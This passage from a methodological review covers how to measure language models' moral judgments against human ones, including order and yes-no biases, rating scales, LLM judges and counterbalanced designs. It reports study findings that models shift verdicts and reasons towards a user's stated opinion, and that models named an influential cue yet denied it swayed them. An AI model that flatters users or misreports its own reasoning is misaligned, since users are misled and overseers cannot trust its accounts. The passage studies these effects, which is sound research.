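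These averages do not estimate sycophancy, because they combine seven kinds of cue. One cue states the user's wish ("I personally would prefer to save [group A]"). Another reports a survey, which a model might reasonably treat as weak evidence, and a third gives three examples showing the model choosing the smaller group. Turning on reasoning generally weakened the effect of cues about the user's preferences and feelings but strengthened the effect of the examples. A single average would hide these opposite changes, so the researcher should report the cues about the user's wishes separately.

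Asking a model whether a cue influenced it doesn't distinguish a format artifact from sycophancy either. Blandfort and colleagues asked after the model had chosen, and in 78% of trials with a significant reversal, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

### Separating the user's view from the order of the arguments

In longer conversations, the user's opinion and the order of the arguments can both affect the answer. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models. The simulated user favoured taking an action, opposed it, or gave no opinion. The argument for acting came either before or after the argument against, in one message or spread over two.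 Each conversation ended with an open question, such as "So what do I do?", so a bias towards saying "yes" could not affect the answer.

The models shifted towards the user's view by up to 6.5% on average, while changing the order of the arguments altered 13% to 22% of judgments. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a net shift and the second is a flip rate, which includes changes that cancel out. They therefore don't show that order matters two or three times as much as the user's opinion. Some of the changes in judgment after reordering may also be noise, because the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the conversations with more random seeds.

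Comparing conversations that include a user's opinion with those that don't has another weakness. Tennant and colleagues introduced the opinion by replacing the model's first reply with a scripted one: "Well, what do you think you should do?" The conversations without an opinion did not include this exchange. Comparing users who favour the action with users who oppose it better isolates the effect of the opinion, because the script is the same for both.

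Even varying order separately does not fully isolate a format effect. A user who raises an objection in a second message may seem to be arguing for it, as Tennant and colleagues acknowledge. If a model gives that objection extra weight, the cause could be a bias towards the latest argument or deference to the user's apparent view. Putting both arguments in a single message makes deference a less likely explanation.

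The models changed both their verdicts and their reasons to suit the user's opinion, so a well-argued explanation isn't evidence that the verdict was independent of the user.

Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, first measured the effect of answer order without attributing either answer to the user. They took 100 factual questions and presented the right and wrong answers to each as a bet between two of the user's friends. All four models tested leaned towards whichever answer came last. The researchers then made the user one of the two bettors. The user had the right answer in half the cases, and the user's answer appeared first in half the cases.

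The tendencies to choose the last answer and to agree with the user reinforced each other, so models agreed with the user more when the user's answer came last. The four-cell deer design could not detect this kind of dependence, and the two-friends bet provides the baseline it lacked.

One label effect remains in the bet. Models had to answer "You" or "Friend", so a bias towards the word "You" would look like siding with the user. Asking the model to name the correct answer instead ("the Nile" or "the Amazon") would avoid this.

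Sycophancy also depended on whether anyone else stood to lose. All four models favoured the user when the user simply asked for confirmation. In the bet, where the friend lost if the user won, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large leaned against the user. An estimate of sycophancy from one situation may therefore have the wrong sign in another.

A simpler pair of prompts from the same study may be the most useful design for moral questions. In one version, the user gives an answer and asks, "Am I right?" In the other, the answer is a friend's and the user asks, "Is my friend right?" A "yes" affirms the proposed answer in both, so subtracting one rate of "yes" from the other cancels any constant bias towards "yes" and leaves the effect of whose answer it is. The bet experiments rely on facts with known answers, but this comparison would work just as well for a moral question such as whether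 to kill an injured deer.

### Reducing order effects without reducing sycophancy

If sycophancy were just a sign of unstable answers, making a model less sensitive to option order should also make it less sycophantic. *Consistency Is Not Validity* provides a test of this. It trains Gemma 4 4B, a small Google model, to produce better moral arguments, using the model's own comparisons of its arguments as the reward. It then measures how often reversing the options changes the model's verdict on ambiguous dilemmas, and how often the model clears both narrators in the pairs from *ELEPHANT*. It also tests the untrained model with four worked examples in the prompt.

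| Version | Verdicts changed by order | Both narrators cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3% | 45.3% |
| After training | 6.6% | 44.0% |
| Untrained, with random examples | 4.3% | 48.8% |
| Untrained, with targeted examples | 2.1% | 26.8% |

Training more than halved the order effect but left the rate of clearing both narrators almost unchanged. Random examples also reduced the order effect without reducing that rate. Two variants of the training reduced the order effect as much as the main version did, but their rate of clearing both narrators was about four points higher.

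The targeted examples lowered both figures, but the researchers used a different set for each test, one to discourage order effects and another to discourage sycophancy. The results therefore do not show that one remedy fixes both problems.

This evidence comes from one small model, with a single training run for each version. The two measures also come from different dilemmas, and the 44% could include general leniency or a pull towards "NTA". Still, the training that reduced order effects did not remove the double clearing, whatever it consists of. A low rate of order changes is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist its user's opinion.

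The improvement did not even carry over to order effects on another task. When the trained model judged which of two human-written arguments was better, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

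## Ratings and free-text answers as checks on forced choices

Averaging over both polarities cancels a yes–no bias, but it cannot recover a stance that the bias has hidden. For example, a model that answers "no" to every yes/no question counts as endorsing the CBR course in none of the "approve" calls and all of the "oppose" calls. Its balanced figure is therefore 50% on every dilemma, whatever it would have chosen in another format.

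Weaker biases also hide a model's stance, though less completely. On a scale from −1 (always the rule) to +1 (always the CBR course), the model's balanced 60% in the first deer example is a stance of +0.20. On any dilemma, the size of the balanced stance plus the size of the yes–no bias cannot exceed 1. When Huang printed "yes" before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had an average bias of −0.91, so the size of its balanced stance could average at most 0.09.

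A researcher can check a forced-choice result by measuring the same stance in a format that lacks the suspected artifact. A numerical rating contains no "yes" or "no", and a free-text answer has no printed options. If the ratings and free-text answers agree with the balanced forced choices, the stance is unlikely to be a by-product of any one format.

### Rating each course separately

Huang asked how morally acceptable each course was and had the model reply with a single whole number. Each dilemma appeared in 24 versions, which crossed four features:

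- the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100)
- the direction of the anchors (whether the top number means "totally acceptable" or "totally unacceptable")
- the wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should")
- the course rated (the CBR course or its alternative)

After converting each rating to run from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable), Huang calculated

θ = mean acceptability of the CBR course − mean acceptability of the other course.

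Suppose a model considers killing the deer 6 out of 10 acceptable and leaving it alone 4 out of 10, but adds one point to every rating it gives.

| What the top number means | Killing the deer | Leaving it alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totally acceptable | 7, or 0.7 | 5, or 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Totally unacceptable | 5, or 0.5 | 7, or 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.4 | θ = +0.2 |

Reversing the anchors removes the extra point from the mean for each course. The subtraction would have removed it from θ in any case.

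Rating both courses also lets respondents who sincerely answer "no" to both "approve" and "oppose" express that view by giving each course a 2. θ alone doesn't show this, because it is zero whether both courses are rated 0.9 or both are rated 0.1. Researchers should therefore report the two mean ratings as well as θ.

### How consistent the ratings were

The 24 versions form 12 pairs, and each pair gives an estimate of θ. Huang measured the spread of these estimates after subtracting the variation expected from repeating the same prompt. Across 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, the spread ranged from 0.10 to 0.21, with a median of 0.14.

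That is small compared with the differences between dilemmas, which spanned at least 1.35 of the axis's 2 points in every configuration, but large compared with many gaps between models and humans. A gap of 10 percentage points in a forced choice equals 0.20 on this axis, so a researcher who used only one rating question could easily create or hide a gap of that size.

Repeating the prompts more often would not have helped much, because in the median configuration random variation between repeats made up 9.8% of the variance across forms, and 40% of repeated prompts got identical answers every time. Of the variance that came from the form, wording accounted for 44.6%, the combination of wording and anchor direction for 25.3%, and anchor direction alone for 19.9%. The choice between a 0–10 and a 0–100 scale accounted for 2–3%. A researcher with a limited budget could drop the 0–100 scale and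 keep all three wordings and both anchor directions.

Some of the wording effect may not be an artifact, because a model that rates mercy killing highly on "acceptable" and moderately on "should" may be using the words correctly.

Huang argues that ratings deserve more trust than yes/no answers because their spread never exceeded 0.21, while the yes–no bias reached 0.91 in the worst case. But several configurations had a yes–no bias below 0.1, smaller than the rating spread of any configuration. Ratings are useful for those models because they measure judgments in a different way, even if they are no cleaner than yes/no answers.

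Ratings do not prevent refusals either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite discussed some dilemmas but declined to rate them numerically, mostly in the two cases about assisted suicide.

### Artifacts of rating scales

Conventional survey scales, which list every answer option, can produce large position effects. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, gave nine models released in 2024 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They asked each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each altered form. When they reversed the scale, all nine models shifted towards the answer that now came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when that answer was listed last instead of first.

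The reversal moved the descriptions but kept the numbers in ascending order, so the last answer still had the highest number. The models may therefore have favoured high numbers rather than the end of the list. A researcher can cancel the effect without knowing which of the two caused it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that flipping the scale changed a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. It then used each direction for half of the samples. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares models with people on short written scenarios, also ran its rating scale in both directions for the models.

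Rupprecht and colleagues also found that models reproduced their original answers less often on longer scales, and they recommend shorter ones. Their test may exaggerate the problem, because they counted a question as fully robust only if the distribution of answers stayed exactly the same. That is harder to achieve with ten options than with four, even if each answer moves by only one step.

Reversing the scale cannot cancel a pull towards the middle, because the midpoint stays in the same place. With eleven options, all but the smallest of the nine models chose the midpoint significantly more often than any other answer. Such a pull would also shrink θ without changing its sign. If a model's ratings would be 0.9 and 0.1 without the pull, and the pull moves each one halfway to the midpoint, the model reports 0.7 and 0.3, and θ falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

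### A questionnaire with varied instructions

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models with people on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which has nine statements rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence, such as a duty to give away money one doesn't need, and four concern instrumental harm, such as accepting innocent deaths if more people survive overall.

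The original instructions describe only points 1, 4 and 7. The models' answers differed significantly between versions of the instructions, so the researchers wrote six versions that listed every option as numbers or words, in normal or reversed order. They let the models reason before answering, ran each version ten times and averaged the results.

Nine of the eleven models with a usable score accepted instrumental harm significantly less than people did, whose mean was 3.31. Ten of fourteen models scored significantly higher than people on impartial beneficence, where people averaged 3.65. The exceptions included GPT-4, at 3.64, and Claude 3 Opus, at 3.13.

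When scores from the original and inverted scales are combined, a model that always answers "7" averages 4, because "7" means "strongly agree" on one scale and "strongly disagree" on the other. Its standard deviation is 3, the largest possible. Falcon 40B came close, with standard deviations of 2.76 and 2.57. Marraffini and colleagues discarded 5 of their 30 measurements for high variance, including both of Falcon 40B's, using a cutoff they chose by eye.

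A model that always answers "4" also averages 4, but with no variance, so it would pass that filter. On impartial beneficence, its score would have been closer to the human average than any model's except GPT-4's. Low variance and closeness to the human average therefore don't show that a model's answers depend on the statements. This objection doesn't undermine the two main findings, because a pull towards the midpoint could not have raised a score above 4 or lowered one below 3.31.

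The human side of the comparison is weaker. The human averages come from an earlier study of 282 people who used the original scale, while the models' averages come from six new versions. Any effect the original format had on people is therefore still part of the gap between models and people. A larger set of 90 statements gave results similar to the original nine in most of the models tested on both, but there are no human answers for the larger set. The test also counted results as similar if they differed by up to a full point, which is larger than several of the gaps between models and people.

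### Letting the model state its decision in words

Huang's other check uses neither scales nor printed options. After the dilemma, one version of the prompt instructed the model that it must decide, that it should state "the single course of action you would take" in its own words, and that it should not answer with "yes", "no" or a letter. Eleven other versions varied the request.

A second model, the judge, then read each reply and recorded whether the writer had chosen the CBR course, had chosen the rule, or had not clearly chosen either. Its task was to report the writer's choice, not its own. Huang ran the whole set through two judges, a Claude Opus model and a GPT model.

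Both judges found the same decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies from nine models. Hedging accounts for less than half of the remaining 564, because in 294 of them the Claude judge refused to process the reply. All 294 replies concerned two veterinary dilemmas, and the GPT judge found a clear decision in 291 of those replies. In only 114 replies, or 0.5%, did neither judge find a decision.

The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both processed. In all 159 disagreements, one judge recorded a decision and the other recorded none, so they never assigned a reply to opposite courses of action.

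Because a judge chooses from a short list of categories, position and label effects could return at this stage. Huang tested for them by swapping the order of the categories and, separately, by replacing their names with neutral ones. Neither change reversed a decision by either judge.

### The audit of hard cases

Two models can agree and both be wrong, so Huang also classified 120 replies personally, without seeing the judges' answers. The sample was deliberately weighted toward difficult replies, such as those on which the judges had disagreed. Huang later reread 25 of them to check whether the classifications were consistent. The last column includes only replies in which both readers found a decision.

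| Comparison | Same classification | Opposite courses |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and the Claude judge | 87.9% | 0 of 91 |
| Huang and the GPT judge | 78.3% | 1 of 83 |
| The two judges | 73.3% | 0 of 74 |
| Huang's first and second readings | 88.0% | 0 of 20 |

Huang agreed with the Claude judge about as often as with an earlier reading of the same reply. The judges' agreement with each other fell from 99.3% to 73.3%, which suggests the higher figure mainly reflects how plainly most replies stated a decision. The uncertainty is whether a vague reply counts as a decision, and researchers can handle this by recording "no clear decision" as a separate result.

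The audit had only one reader, who had also designed the study. The audit is reasonable evidence that the judges rarely reverse a decision, but it is a poor basis for estimating their error rate on ordinary replies. A new study should have at least two independent people read a random sample as well as the hard cases.

### Whether the instruments agreed

For each configuration, Huang calculated the correlation between the free-text decisions and θ across 18 dilemmas. The median was 0.87, and values ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. The median correlation between the free-text decisions and the balanced yes/no answers was also 0.87.

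The lowest correlation with the yes/no answers was 0.70, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off. This configuration's bias had left little room for its stance to affect those answers. Its free-text decisions still correlated at 0.84 with its ratings, so the model had a stance that the yes/no questions measured poorly.

A single correlation of 0.87 from 18 dilemmas has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.95. Even that interval is too narrow, because some of the dilemmas are versions of the same story. The stronger evidence for agreement is that all 21 configurations tested had strong positive correlations.

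Constant differences also don't affect correlation. If a model's ratings favoured the CBR course by 0.3 more than its free-text decisions did on every dilemma, the correlation would be perfect, but that difference could account for an entire model–human gap. Before using either instrument to measure such a gap, a researcher should also check how often the ratings and free-text decisions fall on the same side of zero.

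Ratings and free-text answers will rarely show a preference of the same size, even when both favor the same course of action. A model that slightly prefers one course may rate the two 0.6 and 0.5 but choose the first every time it has to decide in free text, which would give a preference of +0.1 from the ratings and +1 from the free text.

### Asking for a decision or for advice

These results seem to conflict with those of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, whose models often changed their verdicts on forum posts when they replied without instructions. Both studies removed the printed options, but only Huang's models still had to choose between two courses of action. A model given just a forum post could offer advice without a verdict.

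The difference also affects the second model's task. The model can easily transcribe "I would end its suffering", but it has to interpret a page of advice to assign blame, so the high agreement between Huang's judges doesn't carry over to open-ended advice.

Forcing a choice works better for estimating a model's stance, particularly if the human sample also had to choose. Free-text answers work better for finding out what users will be told. The appropriate human comparison for these answers is advice that people wrote in response to the same posts, classified in the same way, rather than votes for a verdict.

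A forced choice between two courses may leave out the one that the respondent would prefer. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* added a compromise and a reframed alternative to the two original options and shuffled all four. People and most of the fifteen models chose the compromise most often. Huang's 97.5% is therefore evidence that models will choose when told to, but not that they would choose either course over other alternatives.

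Demanding a decision can also influence which option a model chooses. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that instructions such as "take a clear stance" have this effect. If the model's prompt includes "You must decide", the human questionnaire should include it too.

### A stable stance on an unknown scale

Agreement between instruments can show that an unusual result reflects a model's stance and not a misread scale, as it did for Gemini 3 Flash. On a dilemma about Rwanda, θ was +0.99 for this model, while the other models averaged about −0.67. To check whether the model had misread the scale, Huang read about twenty of its raw answers on the three dilemmas where it differed most. The model rated the sacrificial course as acceptable whether high or low numbers meant acceptable. It gave arguments for that course before rating it, and it also chose that course in free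 text.

Matching answers on every instrument don't show that the sacrifice was right, because a model that consistently endorsed cruelty would also give matching answers. To assess whether a judgment is sound, a researcher needs other evidence, such as whether the judgment changes when the morally relevant facts do.

All three instruments also used the same story texts, so agreement between them rules out artifacts of the response format but not artifacts of the story's wording. A loaded phrase that pushes a model towards one course can shift its ratings, free text and yes/no answers together. So can a memorised answer, which is possible because these dilemmas are published.

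Agreement also does not put models and people on a common scale. In Huang's data, the human figure for the Rwanda dilemma is −0.19, meaning about 40% of people chose the CBR course. The human figure measures how people divided, while θ measures how much better a model rated one course than the other, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful gap.

Even between models, the same θ can correspond to very different choices. Leaving out format bias, Huang models the probability of choosing the CBR course as

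P(CBR) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ/*s*)),

where a smaller *s* means that the choice switches more sharply as θ crosses zero. The fitted values of *s* ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. With θ = +0.1, a model at the lower end would choose the CBR course 97% of the time and one at the upper end 53%. The first model may be more decisive, or it may simply use a narrower part of the rating scale, and the ratings alone cannot show which.

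Asking people the same rating questions as models would put both sets of answers on the same scale, although a person's 7 and a model's 7 might still mean different things. Comparisons of which course of action each group rates higher, and how each ranks the dilemmas, depend less on how respondents use the scale.

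## Working out how much of the gap to humans remains

Choice rates avoid the problem of scale because they are percentages of answers to the same question for both people and the model. If researchers also ask the reversed question, they can split the gap between them into a part due to stance and a part due to format.

For each dilemma, let *p*₊ be the share of answers endorsing the CBR course when "yes" means that course, and *p*₋ the share endorsing it when "yes" means the rule. The stance is *z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1, and the yes–no bias is *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋. Adding them gives *z* + *b* = 2*p*₊ − 1, so

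*p*₊ = ½(1 + *z* + *b*).

With m for the model and h for humans, the gap on the original question is

gap = ½[(*z*ₘ − *z*ₕ) + (*b*ₘ − *b*ₕ)].

Reversing the question changes the sign of the format part but not the stance part. Half the difference in *z* is the stance part, and half the difference in *b* is the format part.

Suppose a study uses 20 dilemmas and two models. On the original question, people endorse the CBR course in 60% of answers and each model does so in 30%. (All of these figures are invented.)

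| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR course endorsed when "yes" means that course | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| CBR course endorsed when "yes" means the rule | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Stance, *z* | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Yes–no bias, *b* | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Stance part of the gap | | −5 points | −25 points |
| Format part of the gap | | −25 points | −5 points |

The original question cannot distinguish Model A, which mostly leans towards answering "no", from Model B, which favours the rule much more than people do.

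The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Put the original question and its reversal to the model in separate calls, with no user opinion in the prompt.
2. Give each version to a random half of the human sample.
3. Calculate *z* and *b* for the model and for people on each dilemma.
4. Halve the two differences and average each of them over the dilemmas.
5. Test any remaining stance difference with paraphrases and free-text answers, again using people as well as the model.

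If the prompt has to include a user's opinion, the researcher also needs to vary which side the user takes.

The format part of the gap depends on the pair of questions as well as the model. Huang reversed polarity in two ways, by swapping "approve" for "oppose" and by rewriting the whole question as Cheung and colleagues had done. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off, *b* was −0.08 with the swapped verb and −0.35 with the rewritten question, while the model's stance barely changed, from −0.16 to −0.11. If people had no bias, the format part would be 4 points in a study that swapped the verb and 17 in one that rewrote the question. People and the model should therefore get the same reversed question.

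A researcher also cannot repair an old study by subtracting a standard correction. Across Huang's configurations, *b* ranged from −0.91 to +0.19, which would add between −45 and +9 points to a one-question gap. Turning on reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the figure from −45 points to −11.

### How certain the remainder is

Model A's remaining 5 points are an average over 20 dilemmas, and another 20 would give a different average. Suppose the stance part has a standard deviation of 18 points across dilemmas. Its standard error is then

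18 / √20 ≈ 4 points,

and the 95% interval is about 8 points either way. Model A's stance difference lies between −13 and +3 points, so the data cannot distinguish it from zero. Model B's lies between −33 and −17, so that difference survives.

Model A's result does not show that the model agrees with people, because a difference of 13 points is still possible. If the true difference is 5 points, the researcher would need about 100 dilemmas for an 80% chance of detecting it.

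These intervals can also be too narrow. Huang ran simulations based on the study's results for eighteen dilemmas and found that nominal 95% intervals from resampling the dilemmas contained the true value about 90% of the time on average. Intervals based on Student's *t* distribution, which allows for small samples, contained it 93% of the time. If the same people answered every dilemma, the calculation should resample people as well, because an unusually rule-minded sample would shift the human figure on all the dilemmas.

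### The human questionnaire or a counterbalanced one

The main objection to this procedure is that it changes the questionnaire. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions that about 1,700 Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. Because the questions were the same, the raw gap, including format effects, is the right measure of whether a model could stand in for people on that questionnaire.

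The evidence is weaker for the paper's conclusions about how the models reason. Four of the dilemmas were yes-or-no questions about pushing a stranger off a footbridge to save five workers, keeping money from a lost wallet, lying on a résumé and meeting a judge socially to win a case. Both models answered "no" to all four, and the paper presents this as following moral rules. But "no" was the rule-following answer every time, so a general tendency to answer "no" would have produced the same result.

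Both models accepted removing one's own son from a ventilator to save five other patients, so neither said "no" to everything. The paper concludes that the models follow rules in everyday cases and give more mixed answers in medical ones. But all three everyday dilemmas used yes-or-no questions, while most of the medical ones used ratings from 1 to 7, so the format mostly changed along with the context.

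The results for these four dilemmas also list only one answer per model. A model that answered "yes" to the footbridge question in 36% of calls, about the rate among people answering in Persian or English, would have a 64% chance of answering "no" on any one call. Even a model that answered "yes" 90% of the time would answer "no" in one call in ten, so a single "no" can't rule out such a model.

The researchers did reorder the options as a side check. However, the table they cite for the results gives the agreement between successive model versions, which was 82.4% for ChatGPT 4 and 5 and 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the order mattered. (The percentages would fit 14 and 12 matching answers out of 17, in which case each answer is worth 6 points.)

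A researcher can usually use both approaches by including the exact human questionnaire as one version in the counterbalanced design, since the additional model calls are cheap. The researcher can then report the raw gap on the original questions, followed by how much of it comes from stance and how much from format.

### Why people need the reversed questions too

Counterbalancing only the model's questions leaves half of the human bias, ½*b*ₕ, in the human figure. For everyday dilemmas, 404 Media reported a 4.6-point difference between people's answers to the two versions, so a human rate from one version would be off by 2.3 points. That error is small compared with Model B's 25 points but nearly half of Model A's 5.

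Splitting the human sample between two versions does not make the estimate of stance less precise. With 400 people who are close to evenly divided, the standard error is 2.5 points whether all of them answer one version or 200 answer each. Researchers can also use the split sample to estimate the human bias, which they cannot do with a single version.

If researchers can't collect more human data, they can still calculate how much an unmeasured bias would matter. If *b*ₕ could be anywhere from −0.10 to +0.10, the human rate is uncertain by 5 points in either direction. Model A's stance part would then be between −10 and 0 points, and Model B's between −30 and −20, before allowing for sampling error.

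The language of the questionnaire can also matter. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, 37% of those answering in Persian said "yes" to pushing the stranger in the footbridge question, compared with 35% in English and 50% in Arabic. Some of this variation may arise because people who studied Arabic differ from those who studied English. Still, a model that said "yes" 43% of the time would do so more often than people answering in Persian and less often than people answering in Arabic.

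### A reported difference in moral foundations

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) reports a difference between model and human values on a larger set of questions. The study uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis gave 21 models 116 one-sentence vignettes, such as one about a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play, and asked them to rate how wrong the behaviour was from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The human ratings came from a survey published in 2015, whose sample Kirgis describes as nationally representative of Americans.

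On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. For most providers, the ratings from larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

Kirgis sent every vignette in a separate call, so earlier questions could not influence later ones. To reduce random variation, he averaged the answers from ten calls or used the model's probabilities for its three most likely answers where the provider made these available. But he reports no version with the scale reversed, the options reordered or the question reworded. Higher numbers always meant "more wrong" and always came later in the list.

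A general pull towards high numbers cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would raise the ratings for all six foundations. But it could create a difference on any one of them. If the pull added 0.2 to every model rating, the comparison would overstate the models' extra severity about care by 0.2 and understate their leniency about loyalty by the same amount. The contrast between care and loyalty would not change, so it is better evidence than either result alone.

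A tendency to use more of the scale is harder to dismiss. Suppose people give a cruel act 3.0 and a disloyal one 1.5, and a model agrees with them but spreads its ratings 1.4 times as widely around the midpoint of 2. The model would report 3.4 and 1.3, so it would look harsher about cruelty and more lenient about disloyalty even though it ranked the acts as people did. If more capable models use the scale more fully, this could also explain why their ratings are further from the human ones.

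A researcher could test this with the existing data by comparing vignettes from different foundations that people rated equally wrong. If the model still rated the disloyal acts lower than the others, a wider spread of ratings could not explain the difference. Reversing the scale would require new calls to the model but would also show whether the pull towards high numbers exists.

The two ways of averaging could also create small differences between providers. As printed, the formula multiplies each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and adds the results, without dividing by the total probability. If those three ratings account for 95% of the probability, an average of 3.00 becomes 2.85. This affects xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, while the other models' ratings are ordinary averages of ten calls.

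Kirgis calls the results preliminary and says the main weaknesses are the small number of questions and the single human sample. The mixed pattern makes some real difference in values plausible, but the study cannot show how large that difference is.

### Mistakes that change the conclusion

Treating every call as independent makes a result look far more certain than it is. In Huang's data, the balanced stance of GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off is equivalent to choosing the CBR course 42% of the time. That estimate comes from more than 5,000 calls. Treating the calls as independent would give an interval of about 41% to 43%, but resampling the eighteen dilemmas gives 29% to 56%.

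The narrow interval is acceptable for a claim about only those eighteen dilemmas, but a claim about the model's moral views in general needs the wide one. Comparing the model with people on each dilemma before averaging often narrows the wide interval, because some dilemmas push both towards the same choice.

Biases in opposite directions can also average out. The yes–no bias equals the share of question pairs answered "yes" twice minus the share answered "no" twice. In Lee and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" twice on 23% of pairs and "no" twice on 6%, so its net bias was 17 points, although 29% of the pairs were inconsistent. If both shares were 25%, the bias would be zero and half the pairs would be inconsistent. Lee and colleagues therefore report both shares alongside the share of consistent pairs.

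A small average bias may also reflect an easy set of dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash had an average bias of −0.03 in Huang's study, but it was close to undecided on just three of the eighteen dilemmas. By Huang's estimate, the low figure is partly due to a pull towards the word "no" and an opposing pull towards the first option. Gemini's bias could be much larger on dilemmas where it is closer to undecided.

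Gaps on different dilemmas can cancel in the same way. If a model endorses the CBR course 20 points more than people on ten dilemmas and 20 points less on the other ten, the average gap is zero even though the model differs from people on every dilemma. Averaging the absolute gaps gives 20 points. Random error keeps this average above zero in practice. If the gap on each dilemma has a standard error of 5 points, the average would be about 4 points even if the model and people agreed perfectly. Comparing two random halves of the human sample gives a rough benchmark for the average that random error alone would produce.

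A balanced figure near 50% could come from a model that is torn over every dilemma, one that always answers "no", or one that firmly favours the CBR course in half the dilemmas and the rule in the others. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that a model's views are moderate. The values of *z* and *b* for each dilemma distinguish these three cases. To rule out random answers, the researcher also needs some easy dilemmas like Oh and Demberg's.

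If a model has a strong yes–no bias, the formula can give a stance difference where none exists. Suppose an unbiased model would choose the CBR course 73% of the time, as people do. A bias towards "no" that shifts its log-odds by 2 lowers this to 27% on the original question but raises it only to 95% on the reversed one. The average is 61%, so the formula gives a stance difference of 12 points.

Huang found this sort of compression in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the rewritten questions led both models to answer "no" to almost all of them, their measured stances moved towards zero. If *b* is large, the researcher should not rely on the stance part until a free-text version gives a similar result.

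Finally, the model may change during the study while keeping the same name. Huang repeated matched prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 after seven weeks, using the same model name and settings. With reasoning off, one measure of its order effect shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, while its yes–no contrast stayed at −0.273. The model had also begun refusing to answer two veterinary dilemmas. The order-effect estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eleven matched groups of prompts, and Huang could not identify what caused the change.

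Anthropic says it does not update a model's weights under an existing name, but the software that handles requests can change. Researchers should therefore repeat some early prompts at the end of the study before combining the data. Some variation in the answers is normal. When Huang re-sent identical prompts days to weeks later, 98% to 99% of the answers matched for two Claude models but only 86% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's average stance hardly moved, so changes in individual answers do not by themselves show that the model has changed.

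### What a report should state

- The full text of every version given to people and to the model, including the language and the printed order of the options.
- The raw gap on the original question, then its stance and format parts, each with an interval.
- The numbers of dilemmas, people and calls, and which of these the intervals are based on.
- The stance and yes–no bias for each dilemma, with the shares of double yeses and double noes.
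- The noise floor, and the rate of refusals and invalid answers for each version.
- Whether the prompt contained a user's opinion and, if so, whether the researcher varied it.
- Whether people answered the reversed questions and, if they did not, how large a human bias would remove the remaining gap.
- The exact model name, means of access, system prompt, reasoning setting and dates, with the results of any repeated prompts.
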